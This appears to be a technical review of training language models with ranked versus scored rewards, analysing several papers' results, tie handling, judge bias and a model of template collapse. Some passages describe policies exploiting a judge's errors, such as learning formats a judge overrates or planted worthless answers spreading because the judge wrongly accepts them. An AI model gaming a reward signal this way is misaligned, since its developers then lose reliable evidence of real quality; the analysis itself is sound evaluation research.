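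The proof by Swamy and colleagues applies to the average of all policies during training, and the last checkpoint can be far from that average. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A policy that mostly answers A learns to answer C, then B, then A again, and only its average over time approaches an even mix. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) also proves convergence for the average policy.

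A KL penalty helps here because it leaves the game with only one equilibrium, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains. Munos and colleagues prove that their algorithm's final policy reaches this equilibrium in the simplified case where the policy is a table of probabilities. Their algorithm trains the policy against a blend of its current and initial versions. The method in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) is closer to percentile rewards because it draws both answers from the current policy. It trains in stages and uses the policy after the last stage to approximate the equilibrium.

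Wang and colleagues support fixed anchors by arguing that self-play makes training unstable. They split the gradient of the expected reward into an improvement term and a drift term, which arises because each update also strengthens the opponents, and they attribute the instability to the drift. Because the game is symmetric, a policy's expected reward against itself is one half for any parameters, so the full gradient is zero and the two terms cancel. Training works only because GRPO leaves out the drift term. It treats each reward as a fixed number and pushes the policy toward answers that beat its current ones.

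### Ties and forced orders

Suppose all eight plans are equally good. If the judge can declare ties, every plan gets an average rank of 3.5 and a reward of 0.5, so all advantages are zero and the prompt doesn't change the policy. If the judge has to return a strict order, as in a listwise call, the same plans get advantages from +1.53 to −1.53, and the policy gets a full-sized update based on noise.

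Random orders only make training less steady, because their effects cancel out over many prompts. But if the judge tends to put the longer of two equal plans first, even a weak preference adds up, because each group ranked that way pushes the policy toward length at full strength.

Forcing a strict order also makes the usual safeguard, dynamic sampling, ineffective. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, uses this step to discard groups whose rewards show no variance. A strict ranking of eight responses always gives rewards with a standard deviation of 0.327, so the filter never removes a group.

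When the judge ties some of the plans, the advantages depend on how the ties are grouped. If it ranks four good plans above four bad ones, with ties within each group, the rewards are 0.786 and 0.214 and the advantages are +1 and −1. If it ranks one plan first and ties the other seven, the winner's advantage is +2.65 and the others' is −0.38. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a lone winner a much larger advantage than the 1.53 it would get in a strict order.

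Zhu and colleagues count a tie as a full win and compare each answer with the whole group, including itself. They subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation, so the tie rule matters when the underlying reward is only right or wrong. If one answer in eight is correct, it gets a reward of 1 and the others get 7/8, which gives the correct answer an advantage of only +0.11. If one answer in eight is wrong, its advantage is −0.77. A rare failure therefore moves the policy seven times as much as a rare success. Counting ties as half and comparing each answer only with the others would give +0.5 and −0.5.

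When the judge can't declare ties, repeating the ranking can reveal them. Four listwise calls on equally good plans return four unrelated orders, and averaging each plan's percentile over the calls halves the typical spread, from 0.327 to about 0.16. This helps only if the software skips the division by the standard deviation, which would undo the reduction. Without that division, plans that the judge ranks consistently produce larger updates than plans whose order changes from call to call.

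### Whether the gaps between answers matter

A strict ranking discards margins, or how much better one answer is than the next. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) presents this as an advantage. Developers usually train reward models on pairs of answers, with a label for the one people preferred, so the models learn which answer is better but not by how much. The paper concludes that the order of a reward model's scores is reliable, but the size of the gaps between them adds error.

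Wang and colleagues, by contrast, require rewards to have "margin awareness", meaning that the difference between two rewards is proportional to the difference in quality. They show that if rewards are a linear function of true quality, GRPO computes the same advantages from them as from true quality. They argue that win counts have this property because a much better answer beats more of the other answers.

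Percentile rewards from a strict ranking preserve the order of the plans but not the size of the quality gaps between them. For example, four plans with true qualities of 0.95, 0.94, 0.93 and 0.30 win three, two, one and no comparisons, so their percentile rewards are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The quality gap between the last two is 63 times the gap between the first two, yet the rewards differ by 1/3 in both cases. The difference in reward depends only on how many other plans rank between the two, so it is proportional to the difference in quality only if the plans are evenly spaced in quality.

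Win counts can carry some information about margins when the judge is uncertain. If it picks the first plan over the second in 55% of calls and the third over the fourth in 99%, average wins over many calls reflect that difference. But *RRC* takes the majority verdict on each pair, so 55% and 99% both count as one win. Its cycle-removal step then builds a total order and rewards each answer by the number of siblings below it, which makes the reward gaps between neighbors equal. Policies trained with this step did better than those trained without it, so losing the margins apparently did little harm.

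Whether to keep the margins between scores depends on what causes large gaps. Suppose seven plans have similar scores and the eighth a far lower one. Standardized scores give the eighth about −2.65 and the other seven about +0.38 each. This is sensible if the eighth plan has a serious flaw, such as missing the last train. Ranking would instead spread the seven good plans from +1.53 to −1.09, discouraging three of them. But if the low score is a mistake, ranking limits the eighth plan's penalty to −1.53 and still separates the other plans. Niu and colleagues argue for ranks on these grounds, because a single extreme score shifts the group's mean and obscures the differences among the rest.

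### Training on the order alone

Choi and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues, and Niu and colleagues all compared ranks with scores from the same learned reward model. Both methods therefore order any given group identically and differ only in the gaps between rewards, so the comparisons test the dispute directly. None of them used a language-model judge.

GOPO maps ranks directly to advantages, without percentiles, spacing them evenly from +2 for the best answer to −2 for the worst. Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) and on chat (UltraChat), with 128 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt. GPT-5 compared answers from the GOPO and GRPO policies after the same number of steps. It saw the two answers in random order and chose a winner on each of five criteria, and the answer that won the majority of them won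 the comparison. The table gives GOPO's win rate at the end of training, averaged over three sampling temperatures.

| Policy | Summaries | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 56% | 52% |
| Qwen3-4B | 51% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56% | 57% |

GOPO's lead is modest and uneven. During training, the 8B policy's win rate ranged from 52% to 61% on summaries and from 46% to 59% on chat. GOPO also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half the steps.

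However, GOPO changes the size of the advantages as well as their spacing. Its mean squared advantage is 4(G + 1)/(3(G − 1)), while GRPO's is always 1. For groups of eight, this is 1.71, so each GOPO advantage is 1.31 times what standardized percentiles would give. An optimizer that rescales gradients, such as Adam, cancels much of a constant factor, but the KL penalty still has less weight relative to the larger advantages. Choi and colleagues link the larger gradients to a faster rise in KL divergence from the reference model. They compared policies after equal numbers of steps, not at equal divergence, so part of GOPO's early lead may come from its policy moving away from the reference model faster.

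Zhu and colleagues' advantages are instead small, typically less than a third the size of GRPO's, because they don't divide by the standard deviation. They trained Llama3-8B and Pythia-2.8B and had GPT-4o-mini compare the results with the starting models. Averaged over the two, models trained on ranks won 63.0% of comparisons on summaries and models trained with GRPO won 55.0%; on Anthropic-HH the figures were 65.0% and 55.6%. The GRPO policy's answers grew long and repetitive while its reward kept climbing. Smaller advantages could explain some of this, since the KL penalty then holds the policy closer to its reference. On mathematics, where rewards only mark answers right or wrong and so have no margins for ranking to discard, the two methods were nearly equal at 47.4% and 47.0%.

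Ranks therefore did better than scores with both larger and smaller steps, so step size alone is unlikely to explain both results. Niu and colleagues provide the fairest comparison, because they standardize percentile rewards the same way GRPO standardizes scores. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended writing and tested it on WritingBench, where a critic model grades the texts. Switching from scores to ranks raised the result from 72.9 to 73.6 with one reward model and from 73.1 to 74.7 with another. Better ranking produced a larger gain, with the result reaching 81.3 when they used a ranker they had trained to read several answers together.

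### Ranks combined with correctness

When a program can check answers, ranks can still separate those that are equally correct. Niu and colleagues add a bonus to the correctness reward of 0 or 1:

$$s_i = s_i^{\text{rule}} + \tau\tanh\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{rank}_{\max}}{\mathrm{rank}_i} - 1\right)$$

The ranks start at 1 here, and τ is 0.1, so the bonus can't lift a wrong answer above a correct one. In a group of eight, the three best answers get bonuses of 0.100, 0.0995 and 0.093, and the rest get 0.076, 0.054, 0.032, 0.014 and 0. The curve therefore mostly separates the lower-ranked answers, though the paper describes it as strongly favoring the top ones.

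The bonus stays small only in groups with both right and wrong answers. If all eight answers are correct, the bonuses are the only differences between them, and GRPO scales these up to full size whatever τ is. The lowest-ranked correct answer would then get an advantage of −1.58. Niu and colleagues therefore clip the advantages to at least −0.001 for correct answers and at most +0.001 for wrong ones.

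For these tasks, software first ranks correct answers above wrong ones, then shorter correct answers above longer ones, in steps of 2,048 tokens. The ranker orders only the answers that are still tied. Even the version with pure percentile rewards therefore relies on the answer checker.

They trained two reasoning models on about 16,000 mathematics and logic problems, in groups of eight. The table gives mean accuracy in percent over eight mathematics benchmarks and two sets of logic puzzles.

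| Training method | 1.5B, mathematics | 1.5B, logic | 8B, mathematics | 8B, logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 53.4 | 12.5 | 62.9 | 54.3 |
| DAPO | 54.0 | 17.6 | 64.2 | 63.3 |
| Correctness plus rank bonus | 55.4 | 24.8 | 65.9 | 64.8 |
| Percentile rewards | 55.5 | 18.8 | 64.1 | 61.9 |

The mixture beat GRPO and DAPO in all four columns. Percentile rewards alone did no better than DAPO with the larger model.

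Niu and colleagues attribute the gains to learning from groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, from which GRPO learns nothing. Late in training, fewer than 40% of GRPO's groups still had mixed results. But the quality of the ranking seems to explain only a small part of the gain. When they ranked correct answers above wrong ones but otherwise ordered the answers at random, average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 37.5%, compared with 36.3% for GRPO and 38.0% for the trained ranker, so the random order achieved about 70% of the improvement.

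Clipping is a likely explanation, if the random version kept it. In a group of eight correct answers, a random order makes some of them more likely, and clipping keeps the others from becoming less likely. In a group of eight wrong answers, it makes some less likely and none more likely. The policy therefore learns from correctness in groups where GRPO gets no signal, even though the order is meaningless. Judge-only tasks lack this protection because they have no correctness check for the clipping rule to use.

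Larger groups are less often all right or all wrong, so the benefit of ranks should shrink as groups grow. On the eight mathematics benchmarks, the rank-based method led GRPO by 1.0 point with eight answers per prompt, and the two tied at 55.4% with 16. But the lead was only 0.4 points with four answers, where this explanation would predict the largest lead.

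## Whether ranked rewards train better models than scores

The experiments above took ranks and scores from the same reward model, so both put the answers in the same order. A language-model judge can order answers differently when it ranks them than when it scores them. Four papers compare policies trained on a judge's rankings with policies trained on its scores, and in each, the best policy trained on rankings outperformed those trained on scores.

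| Experiment | Policy | Training judge | Evaluator | Scores | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ArenaRL*, travel plans | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-Max | Qwen3-Max and Claude 4 Sonnet | 16.4% | 41.8% |
| *ArenaRL*, research tasks | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-Max | Qwen3-Max and Claude 4 Sonnet | 25.2% | 64.3% |
| *Tournament-GRPO*, one epoch | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | the training judge | 42.79 | 52.28 |
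| *Tournament-GRPO*, two epochs | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | the training judge | 50.71 | 55.09 |
| *RRC*, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | a trained Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-5 | 35.8% | 41.3% |
| *RankBuffer*, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | the training judge | 72.73 | 82.80 |

The *ArenaRL* figures are win rates against reference answers from commercial models. The *Tournament-GRPO* figures are grades on Deep Research Bench, and they compare the best of five score-based methods with the best of ten tournament settings. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often the evaluator prefers the policy's answer to a fixed reference answer. The two AlpacaEval rows use different evaluators, so the figures in one can't be compared with those in the other.

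### How strong the baselines were

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their policy on about 2,600 example runs per task, then used reinforcement learning on 1,626 travel requests and 2,216 research questions. GRPO with pointwise scores left the travel win rate at 16.4%, the same as after fine-tuning, and GSPO, a variant that computes its update over whole answers instead of single tokens, reached 17.2%. The ranked policy's 25-point lead is therefore over baselines that reinforcement learning barely improved.

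For the baselines, the judge also saw only the answer, not the reasoning and tool calls behind it. Some of the lead may come from the extra information the judge had when it ranked runs, rather than from ranking. A policy trained on pointwise scores for whole runs would separate the two effects, but Zhang and colleagues report no such policy.

The writing experiments are a fairer test, because writing involves no tool calls. Averaged over three benchmarks, the fine-tuned policy scored 72.2, GRPO 73.6 and the ranked policy 80.3. The ranked policy still clearly led GRPO, but by about 7 points instead of 25. On one subtask, answering open-ended questions, the two tied at 79.1.

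The research win rates need a different correction because they count only finished answers, and many runs overflowed the context window before producing one. The fine-tuned policy finished 32 of 100 test prompts, GRPO 17 and the ranked policy 99. GRPO's 25.2% win rate is therefore based on 17 answers. If unfinished runs count as losses, the win rates are roughly 5% for the fine-tuned policy, 4% for GRPO and 64% for the ranked policy.

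Most of that gap comes from how often the models produce an answer. Missing answers are about the easiest defect for a pointwise judge to detect, so it is odd that GRPO made them more common. The baseline may have handled unfinished runs badly, in which case the gap is weak evidence about scoring in general.

*Tournament-GRPO* uses stronger baselines. All methods trained on the same research prompts, with eight rollouts each and the same judge. After one epoch, the five pointwise methods averaged 38.98, while comparing all pairs reached 46.25. In the second epoch, GDPO, a pointwise method that normalizes the scores for each rubric criterion separately before combining them, rose from 40.61 to 50.71, slightly above the 50.57 from comparing all pairs. GRPO with one overall score per answer fell to 32.14, the level of the untrained policy. In this experiment, the choice of score-based method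 mattered more than whether rewards came from scores or ranks.

Tournament-GRPO scored 4.38 points higher than GDPO and 4.52 points higher than the all-pairs baseline. The paper's abstract gives 4.52 as the improvement over the strongest baseline, but GDPO was stronger than all pairs.

Even this lead depends on picking the best of ten tournament settings, each trained only once. The average over all ten was 47.1 after one epoch and 51.8 after two, about one point above the strongest baseline each time. Results for individual settings varied so much that the best of ten runs will look good partly by luck. For example, the setting with eight repeated tournaments in groups of four had the worst result of the ten after the first epoch, 41.17, and the best after the second, 55.09.

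The baseline in *RRC* uses pairwise comparisons rather than pointwise scores. The judge compares each sampled answer with one the policy wrote by greedy decoding, and the reward is the probability that the judge prefers the sampled answer. This probability carries little information once the judge has written out its reasoning, because the verdict is usually settled by then. Wang and colleagues trained a related judge to grade single answers, and 42% of its probabilities were below 0.1 and 46% were above 0.9.

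The ranked policy that reached 41.3% also trained on 64 verdicts per answer (eight votes against each of eight anchors), while the baseline trained on one. But the repeated votes account for only 1.9 points of the ranked policy's lead.

Wang and colleagues checked whether the extra computation explains the lead. Using a smaller, 3-billion-parameter judge, they gave the baseline as many judge calls as the ranked methods. The baseline reached 32.8% with majority votes and 30.1% with averaged probabilities, compared with 36.4% for ranking siblings and 35.8% for ranking against anchors. It probably still trailed because repeated calls compare an answer with the same greedy answer each time, while ranking compares it with several different answers.

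*RankBuffer* tests the most methods in one setup. On AlpacaEval 2, the untrained policy scored 31.11, GRPO 72.73, DAPO 74.22 and the policy trained with stored lists 82.80. Its lead over DAPO was smaller on the other three benchmarks, at 2 to 4 points on Arena-Hard and WildBench and about 1 point on WritingBench. Averaged over all four benchmarks, the policy trained with stored lists scored 57.3, DAPO 53.4 and GRPO 53.1.

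Most other ranking methods also beat DAPO, but ranking against fixed anchors did worse than both DAPO and GRPO. GDPO, the best pointwise method in *Tournament-GRPO*, averaged only 48.6. The best pointwise method therefore differs between the two papers, and beating plain GRPO does not show that ranking is better than well-tuned scoring.

### When the training judge also grades the results

Suppose a judge overrates reports with many headings. Training on its verdicts teaches the policy to add headings, and if the same judge then evaluates the policy, it will overrate those reports too. Policies trained on rankings may benefit more from this than policies trained on scores, because rankings may convey the judge's preferences, including its mistakes, more sharply. If the rank-trained policy leads when that judge evaluates both, the lead could reflect both better answers and a closer fit to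 the judge's mistakes.

This problem affects the main tables in *Tournament-GRPO* and all four benchmarks in *RankBuffer*. *RankBuffer* reports no results from a second judge or human raters, so the paper offers no independent check of its ten-point lead on AlpacaEval 2.

In an appendix, Yang and colleagues had Qwen3-30B-A3B, which had no part in the training rewards, grade the policies from the end of the first epoch. The four tournament policies scored between 38.6 and 43.1, the all-pairs policy 35.5, the best pointwise policy 33.5 and the untrained policy 14.1. The tournament policies therefore still led under a different judge.

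The order of the baselines changed under the new judge. GRPO with a separate score for each criterion went from the best pointwise method under the training judge to the worst, at 24.2. Repeating the evaluation three times gave standard deviations of at most 0.1, but this measures only the evaluator's consistency, and another training run could still differ by several points. The new judge also comes from the same Qwen family as the old one, and it graded only policies from before the second epoch, when GDPO caught up.

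Tournaments also beat GRPO in other appendix experiments. With a policy of 3 billion parameters, they scored 45.9 to 48.9 after the second training stage, against 41.7 for the better of two GRPO baselines. With Qwen3-30B-A3B as the training judge, the figures were 49.3 to 55.8 against 47.7. Neither experiment included GDPO or all pairs. The differences were much smaller on HealthBench-Professional, a medical benchmark. Tournaments scored 51.1 to 52.5, all pairs 51.7 and the pointwise methods 48.2 to 50.6, compared with 47.3 for the untrained policy.

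*RRC* separates training and evaluation best. Its training judge is a Llama model trained on 40,500 preference examples, while GPT-5 makes the final comparison on AlpacaEval 2. Wang and colleagues also tested the policies on questions with known answers, where scores don't depend on a judge's preferences. The table gives the results with the 8-billion-parameter judge.

| Policy | MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | MATH-500 |
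|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 55.4% | 38.8% |
| Probability reward | 51.4% | 41.2% |
| Fixed anchors, eight votes | 56.9% | 48.6% |

The probability reward lowered general knowledge by 4 points, while the ranked reward raised it slightly and improved mathematics much more. This is the best evidence in the four papers that ranking does more than raise a judge's scores, although exam accuracy doesn't measure the quality of open-ended answers.

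In *ArenaRL*, Qwen3-Max is both the training judge and one of two evaluators, and the published win rates average its results with those of Claude 4 Sonnet. Including Qwen3-Max may well have enlarged the average lead. It is unlikely to explain the whole lead on travel plans, because the lead would then have to be 51 points in Qwen3-Max's results and zero in Claude 4 Sonnet's.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the evaluators' verdicts with human ones and found 73.9% agreement across travel and research. They take this as a sign that the gains don't simply reflect overfitting to the judge. The agreement supports the evaluators in general, but the roughly one quarter of verdicts that differed from the human ones could still favor the ranked policy. Separate agreement rates for the ranked and score-trained policies would show whether they do.

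The paper's business tests used data from Amap, Alibaba's map service. For place searches with explicit criteria, the paper reports a "75% to 83% gain" in accuracy, which presumably means an increase from 75% to 83%. On open-ended travel planning, an unspecified "core business metric" rose from 69% to 80%. The search result is useful because accuracy is clearly defined for that task. Both tests show that the policy trained on ranks improved on the existing baseline, but neither includes a policy trained on scores, so they don't show whether scores would have done as well.

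### A judge trained to rank

A general-purpose judge may be too slow or too expensive to rank every group, so Yang and colleagues trained a small one for translation, called GRRM. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B on Gemini-2.5-Pro's evaluations of groups of translations, then used reinforcement learning with the share of correctly ordered pairs as the main reward. GRRM reads all translations of a sentence together, writes a comparison, ranks the translations and gives them scores that must follow the ranking. GRPO uses the scores, so the gaps between them still affect training.

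Averaged over five sets with human ratings and one of difficult expressions, GRRM, which reads a group of translations together, ordered 64.4% of pairs correctly. A similar judge that graded translations one at a time got 48.6% right. Ties explain part of this gap, since a tie counts as an error unless the true ratings also tie. A conventional reward model, which outputs a score without written analysis, got 62.1% right. It did about as well as GRRM on ordinary text but worse on idioms, slang and technical terms, where it scored 58.8% and GRRM scored 73.9%. Reading the group together seems to help mainly when a wrong translation looks plausible on its own.

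The translation policy also started from Qwen2.5-7B. After training with GRRM, it scored higher than the fine-tuned policy on translation from English into seven languages. The average gain was 7.5 points on BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning to a human translation, and 16 points from a language-model judge that was also given the human translation.

BLEURT provides a check that doesn't rely on the training judge, but the comparison overstates the effect of ranking. Fine-tuning used only Chinese and English, while reinforcement learning used about 150,000 samples in ten languages. Some of the improvement in German or Spanish may therefore come from training in those languages rather than from ranking.

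### Whether finer distinctions help

Ranking gives different rewards to answers in the same group, where scores would often tie. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested whether such distinctions help by comparing coarse and fine scores, without using rankings. They trained two policies, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, on medical and scientific questions, using groups of eight answers. The training judge, either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B, assessed each rubric criterion as true or false in some runs and on a scale from 0 to 10 in others. A separate model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the trained policies, and the results are averages over repeated runs.

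The 0–10 ratings reduced ties between siblings in all eight training setups. Policies trained on them scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons, but the benefit depended on the judge. With GPT-OSS-20B, the stronger judge, these policies scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, by an average of 1.1 points on a 100-point scale. With the smaller judge, they scored higher in only three of eight.

Ratings distinguished between answers better than true-or-false verdicts did, but they were not more accurate on each criterion. With GPT-OSS-20B, they agreed less often with the majority view of three stronger models. These results are compatible because GRPO needs the right order among answers to the same prompt, and a judge that is too lenient about a criterion can still identify which of two answers satisfies it better.

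The study's other variations show that ties are only one factor. When the judge assessed all criteria in one call instead of separately, ties increased in seven of eight setups and the policies did better in only 6 of 16 comparisons. But the judge's accuracy also fell in seven setups, so the ties may not be the cause. Asking for the verdict before the written critique gave the best policy in 12 of 16 cases without consistently reducing ties.

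Ranking answers more finely also helped. Removing the listwise step in *RankBuffer* caused the 3-point drop because it left answers between the same two anchors tied. Even this coarser ranking did slightly better than DAPO with pointwise scores.

*Tournament-GRPO* gives mixed support to the idea that scores fail because answers become too similar late in training. Four of its five pointwise methods gained at most 1.4 points in the second epoch or got worse, as this idea predicts, but the fifth, GDPO, gained ten. GDPO normalizes each criterion separately, which keeps a criterion with little variation from disappearing in the total, so some of the lost signal may be recoverable without ranking.

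### What the benchmarks leave out

The higher scores don't rule out template collapse, because none of the six evaluations measures how much answers to the same prompt vary or how similar answers to different prompts are. The benchmarks grade one answer at a time, sometimes next to a reference answer. A policy could give all 100 research questions the same outline, the same kind of introduction and the same closing recommendations without losing points, as long as the evaluator rated each report highly on its own.

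### When ranking is worth its cost

If a program can check the answers, its verdict should determine the reward, and ranks should at most break ties.

For other tasks, ranking can require many more judge tokens. In *RankBuffer*, pointwise GRPO used 25 million judge tokens over the whole training run, compared with 89 million for the stored list, 155 million for the seeded knockout and about 190 to 200 million for all pairs. GDPO used 87 million, nearly as many as the stored list, because it scores each criterion separately. The effect on training time depends on the software. Wang and colleagues ran eight copies of the judge in parallel and overlapped judging with training, so comparing all pairs increased training time only from 10.5 to 13.2 hours.

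A small test before training can show whether ranking is worth the extra resources. Researchers can take some groups of answers from the current policy, have the judge score every answer twice, and count how many answers tie within a group and how many pairs change order. They can then have the judge rank the same groups twice with the answers shuffled, and have people compare a sample of the pairs. Ranking is justified if it agrees with people clearly more often than the scores do.

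If the scores do poorly, simpler fixes are worth trying before ranking. The judge can rate each criterion from 0 to 10 in its own call and give the verdict before the critique. Normalizing each criterion separately, as GDPO does, may also help, though GDPO's results varied between papers. If the answers still tie or change order, ranking is the better choice. This is most likely for long reports, plans and creative writing, where several answers satisfy the same criteria to different degrees.

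Pointwise scores are enough when answers differ obviously or when a detailed rubric separates them. They can also improve answers without any training. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, choosing the highest-scoring of 4 answers raised the separate evaluator's grade by 7.8 points on average, and choosing from 40 raised it by 17.2. This method requires a rubric for every question and many answers per request, so it suits occasional difficult requests better than a high-traffic service.

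The money spent on ranking could instead pay for a larger judge. On AlpacaEval 2, *RRC*'s probability reward reached 35.8% with the 8-billion-parameter judge, the same score as ranking against anchors with the 3-billion-parameter judge. But on the other four benchmarks, ranking with the smaller judge scored 2 to 8.5 points higher. If the budget allows only one change, a trial run of each is safer than assuming that a larger judge will make ranking unnecessary.

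## How training on ranks can end in one template

Ranked rewards can push a policy toward a single form of answer even if the judge rates that form only slightly higher than others. Neither the benchmarks nor the flat reward curve would show that the policy has begun to answer everything in the same way.

### Two kinds of sameness

Suppose the policy writes eight plans for the evening trip from Beijing to Tianjin, and all eight choose the same train and the same taxi in Tianjin. For a week by the sea with two small children, it writes a quite different plan, and again all eight are the same. This policy has lost diversity within a prompt, but its answers still depend on the request. If only one train fits the request, the sameness does no harm.

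Another policy shows template collapse. Its plans use different trains, but every plan opens with a summary table, offers a cheap, a medium and a comfortable option, and ends with a packing list. It uses the same table, options and packing list for the week by the sea and for a question about whether Tianjin station has luggage lockers.

| | Repeated answers differ | Repeated answers are alike |
|---|---|---|
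| Answers follow the prompt | Several trains for Tianjin, several beaches for the family | One train for Tianjin, one beach for the family |
| Answers follow a template | Table, three options and packing list for every request, with varying trains and beaches | Table, three options and packing list for every request, with the same train or beach each time |

*RAGEN-2* (2026) makes the same distinction for agents' reasoning. Sampling many answers to one prompt shows only whether those answers are alike, so a policy with the varied template in the lower left of the table would pass that test.

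### How a template grows

Let a share p of the policy's answers use the template, and let a templated answer beat any other answer with probability w. An answer's expected percentile reward is its chance of beating a random sibling. For a templated answer, that sibling also uses the template with probability p, which makes the comparison a coin toss. Otherwise the templated answer wins with probability w. The expected rewards are therefore

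$$\text{template: } \frac{p}{2} + (1-p)\,w \qquad\qquad \text{others: } p\,(1-w) + \frac{1-p}{2}$$

Subtracting one from the other cancels every term that contains p and leaves w − 1/2.

As a template spreads, it is compared with copies of itself more often, and its expected reward falls toward one half. The other answers are also compared with the template more often, and their expected reward falls by the same amount, so the gap between them stays the same. The table shows this for w = 0.6, with advantages for strictly ranked groups of eight, where the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.327.

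| Share using the template | Reward, template | Reward, others | Advantage, template | Advantage, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.595 | 0.495 | +0.29 | −0.02 |
| 50% | 0.550 | 0.450 | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| 95% | 0.505 | 0.405 | +0.02 | −0.29 |

The gap in advantage between template responses and all others is about 0.31 in every row. It comes from positive advantages for template responses early in training, and from negative advantages for the other responses late in training.

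To estimate how fast the template spreads, suppose each training step raises its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by exactly the gap in advantage. As p goes from 5% to 95%, the log-odds rise from −2.94 to +2.94, an increase of 5.89.

| Win probability w | Gap in reward | Gap in advantage | Steps from 5% to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 39 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 19 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 8 |
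| 0.95 | 0.45 | 1.37 | 4 |

The template spreads only a few times faster when the judge strongly prefers it than when the preference is weak. A judge that picks the template in 55 of 100 comparisons would look nearly neutral in an audit, but training on its rankings still drives the template to 95% of responses.

### What the model simplifies

The step counts don't predict the length of a real run, where the learning rate sets the step size. Ordinary gradient ascent also slows when the template is very rare or very common, because groups where all or none of the answers use it contain no comparison between the two forms. If a single parameter controls the log-odds, this slowdown multiplies each step by p(1 − p), and the rise takes about 160 steps at w = 0.6 and 36 at w = 0.95. The model also has no KL penalty, which would stop the rise at some point.

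A constant w is a stronger assumption. Suppose the template wins 95% of the time against four fifths of the other answers, but only 50% of the time against the remaining fifth, which are excellent. At first w averages 0.86. As training removes the weak answers, the average falls toward 0.5 and the template's share stops growing. A judge that reads all eight answers in one call might also mark down six that open alike, which would lower w as p rises. A judge that compares two answers at a time has less chance to detect the repetition.

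Cycles in the judge's preferences change the outcome more. Suppose the judge prefers tables to prose, prose to question-and-answer form, and question-and-answer form to tables, each with probability w. The expected reward of tables is then 1/2 + (w − 1/2)(p − q), where p is the share of prose and q is the share of question-and-answer form. When all three shares are equal, training favors none of the forms. Otherwise, a form gains share while the form it beats is more common than the form that beats it, so no form wins permanently.

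That doesn't keep the outputs varied, though. In the log-odds model, each step away from balance lowers the product of the three shares, so the swings widen until nearly all answers take one form, then another. A single checkpoint from such a run could look just like template collapse.

### Which template spreads first

How quickly a template spreads depends on its starting share as well as on w. In the model, a template that starts at 5% of answers with w = 0.6 reaches half of all answers in about ten steps, while one that starts at 0.1% with w = 0.75 takes nine. In practice, though, fewer than 1% of groups of eight answers contain a template that rare, so its early growth depends on chance.

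In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for rewards that mark answers right or wrong. The more often the starting policy writes a correct answer, the more likely that answer is to gain probability, because training can reward only what the policy samples. They call this effect selection bias. For example, with eight rollouts per group, a correct solution that the policy writes 20% of the time appears in 83% of groups, while a correct solution that it writes 2% of the time appears in 15%.

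They also describe a reinforcement bias, in which a correct answer gains probability in proportion to its starting probability. This bias alone would multiply the probabilities of both solutions by the same factor and leave their ratio at ten to one, so the narrowing among correct answers must come from the sampling. The proof concerns variety within a prompt under a correctness reward, but the sampling effect should apply to templates too. If the judge rates several forms equally, the one the policy already uses most has an advantage.

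Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested how both factors combine when a judge accepts or rejects single answers. They planted several kinds of worthless answer in the policy before training. For each kind, they multiplied how often the policy wrote it by how often the judge wrongly accepted it. In all 12 main runs in which one of these kinds spread, the first to spread had the highest product. In some runs, another kind that the judge accepted more often took over later. They explain that a pattern gains while the judge accepts it more often than the group average. The same reasoning applies to ranks, since under percentile rewards a pattern gains while it beats more than half of the other answers in its group.

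### Why the template reaches other prompts

So far p has been the share of answers to a single prompt. A template spreads to other prompts because the policy uses the same weights for all of them. An update that makes a summary table more likely for the Tianjin trip also makes one somewhat more likely for the week by the sea, and for requests that weren't in the training data.

Suppose opening with a table wins 65% of comparisons on 90% of prompts and 35% on the rest, such as short factual questions. If the policy learns a single habit for all prompts, the average gap in advantage is 0.37, and the share of responses that open with a table rises from 5% to 95% in 16 steps, even on the prompts where the table usually loses. The policy can learn to drop the table for short questions, but it has to learn to treat them differently from other prompts, and only a tenth of the groups provide evidence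 for doing so.

That evidence also becomes scarcer as the table becomes more common. The policy can unlearn the table for short questions only if it samples some answers without one and the judge ranks them higher. When 95% of its answers open with a table, 34% of groups contain at least one that doesn't. At 99%, only 8% of groups do, and at 99.9%, fewer than 1% do. A template that spreads by generalization can therefore persist on prompts where the judge would rank answers without it higher.

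The reward does not penalize reusing one template across prompts, because the judge compares only answers to the same prompt. A policy can therefore earn the same reward with one outline for every prompt as with a new outline for each.

Pointwise scoring also misses a template that repeats across prompts. So do the stored lists in *RankBuffer*, because each list holds answers to only one prompt. Once every answer in a group uses the template, the template no longer affects their order.

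### What the ranking measures after the template has won

When 95% of answers use the template, all eight answers use it in 66% of groups, and this rises to 92% of groups when 99% of answers use it. If the judge must rank answers without ties, these groups still get full-sized advantages, although their answers may differ only in a few details.

These updates mostly change the places where the plans differ, such as the choice of train, and leave the template almost untouched. If all eight plans begin with the same words, those words get an advantage of +1.53 from one plan and −1.53 from another, and the effects cancel because the advantages in a group add up to zero. They cancel exactly only if the training objective gives every token the same weight. Versions that average over the length of each answer leave a remainder.

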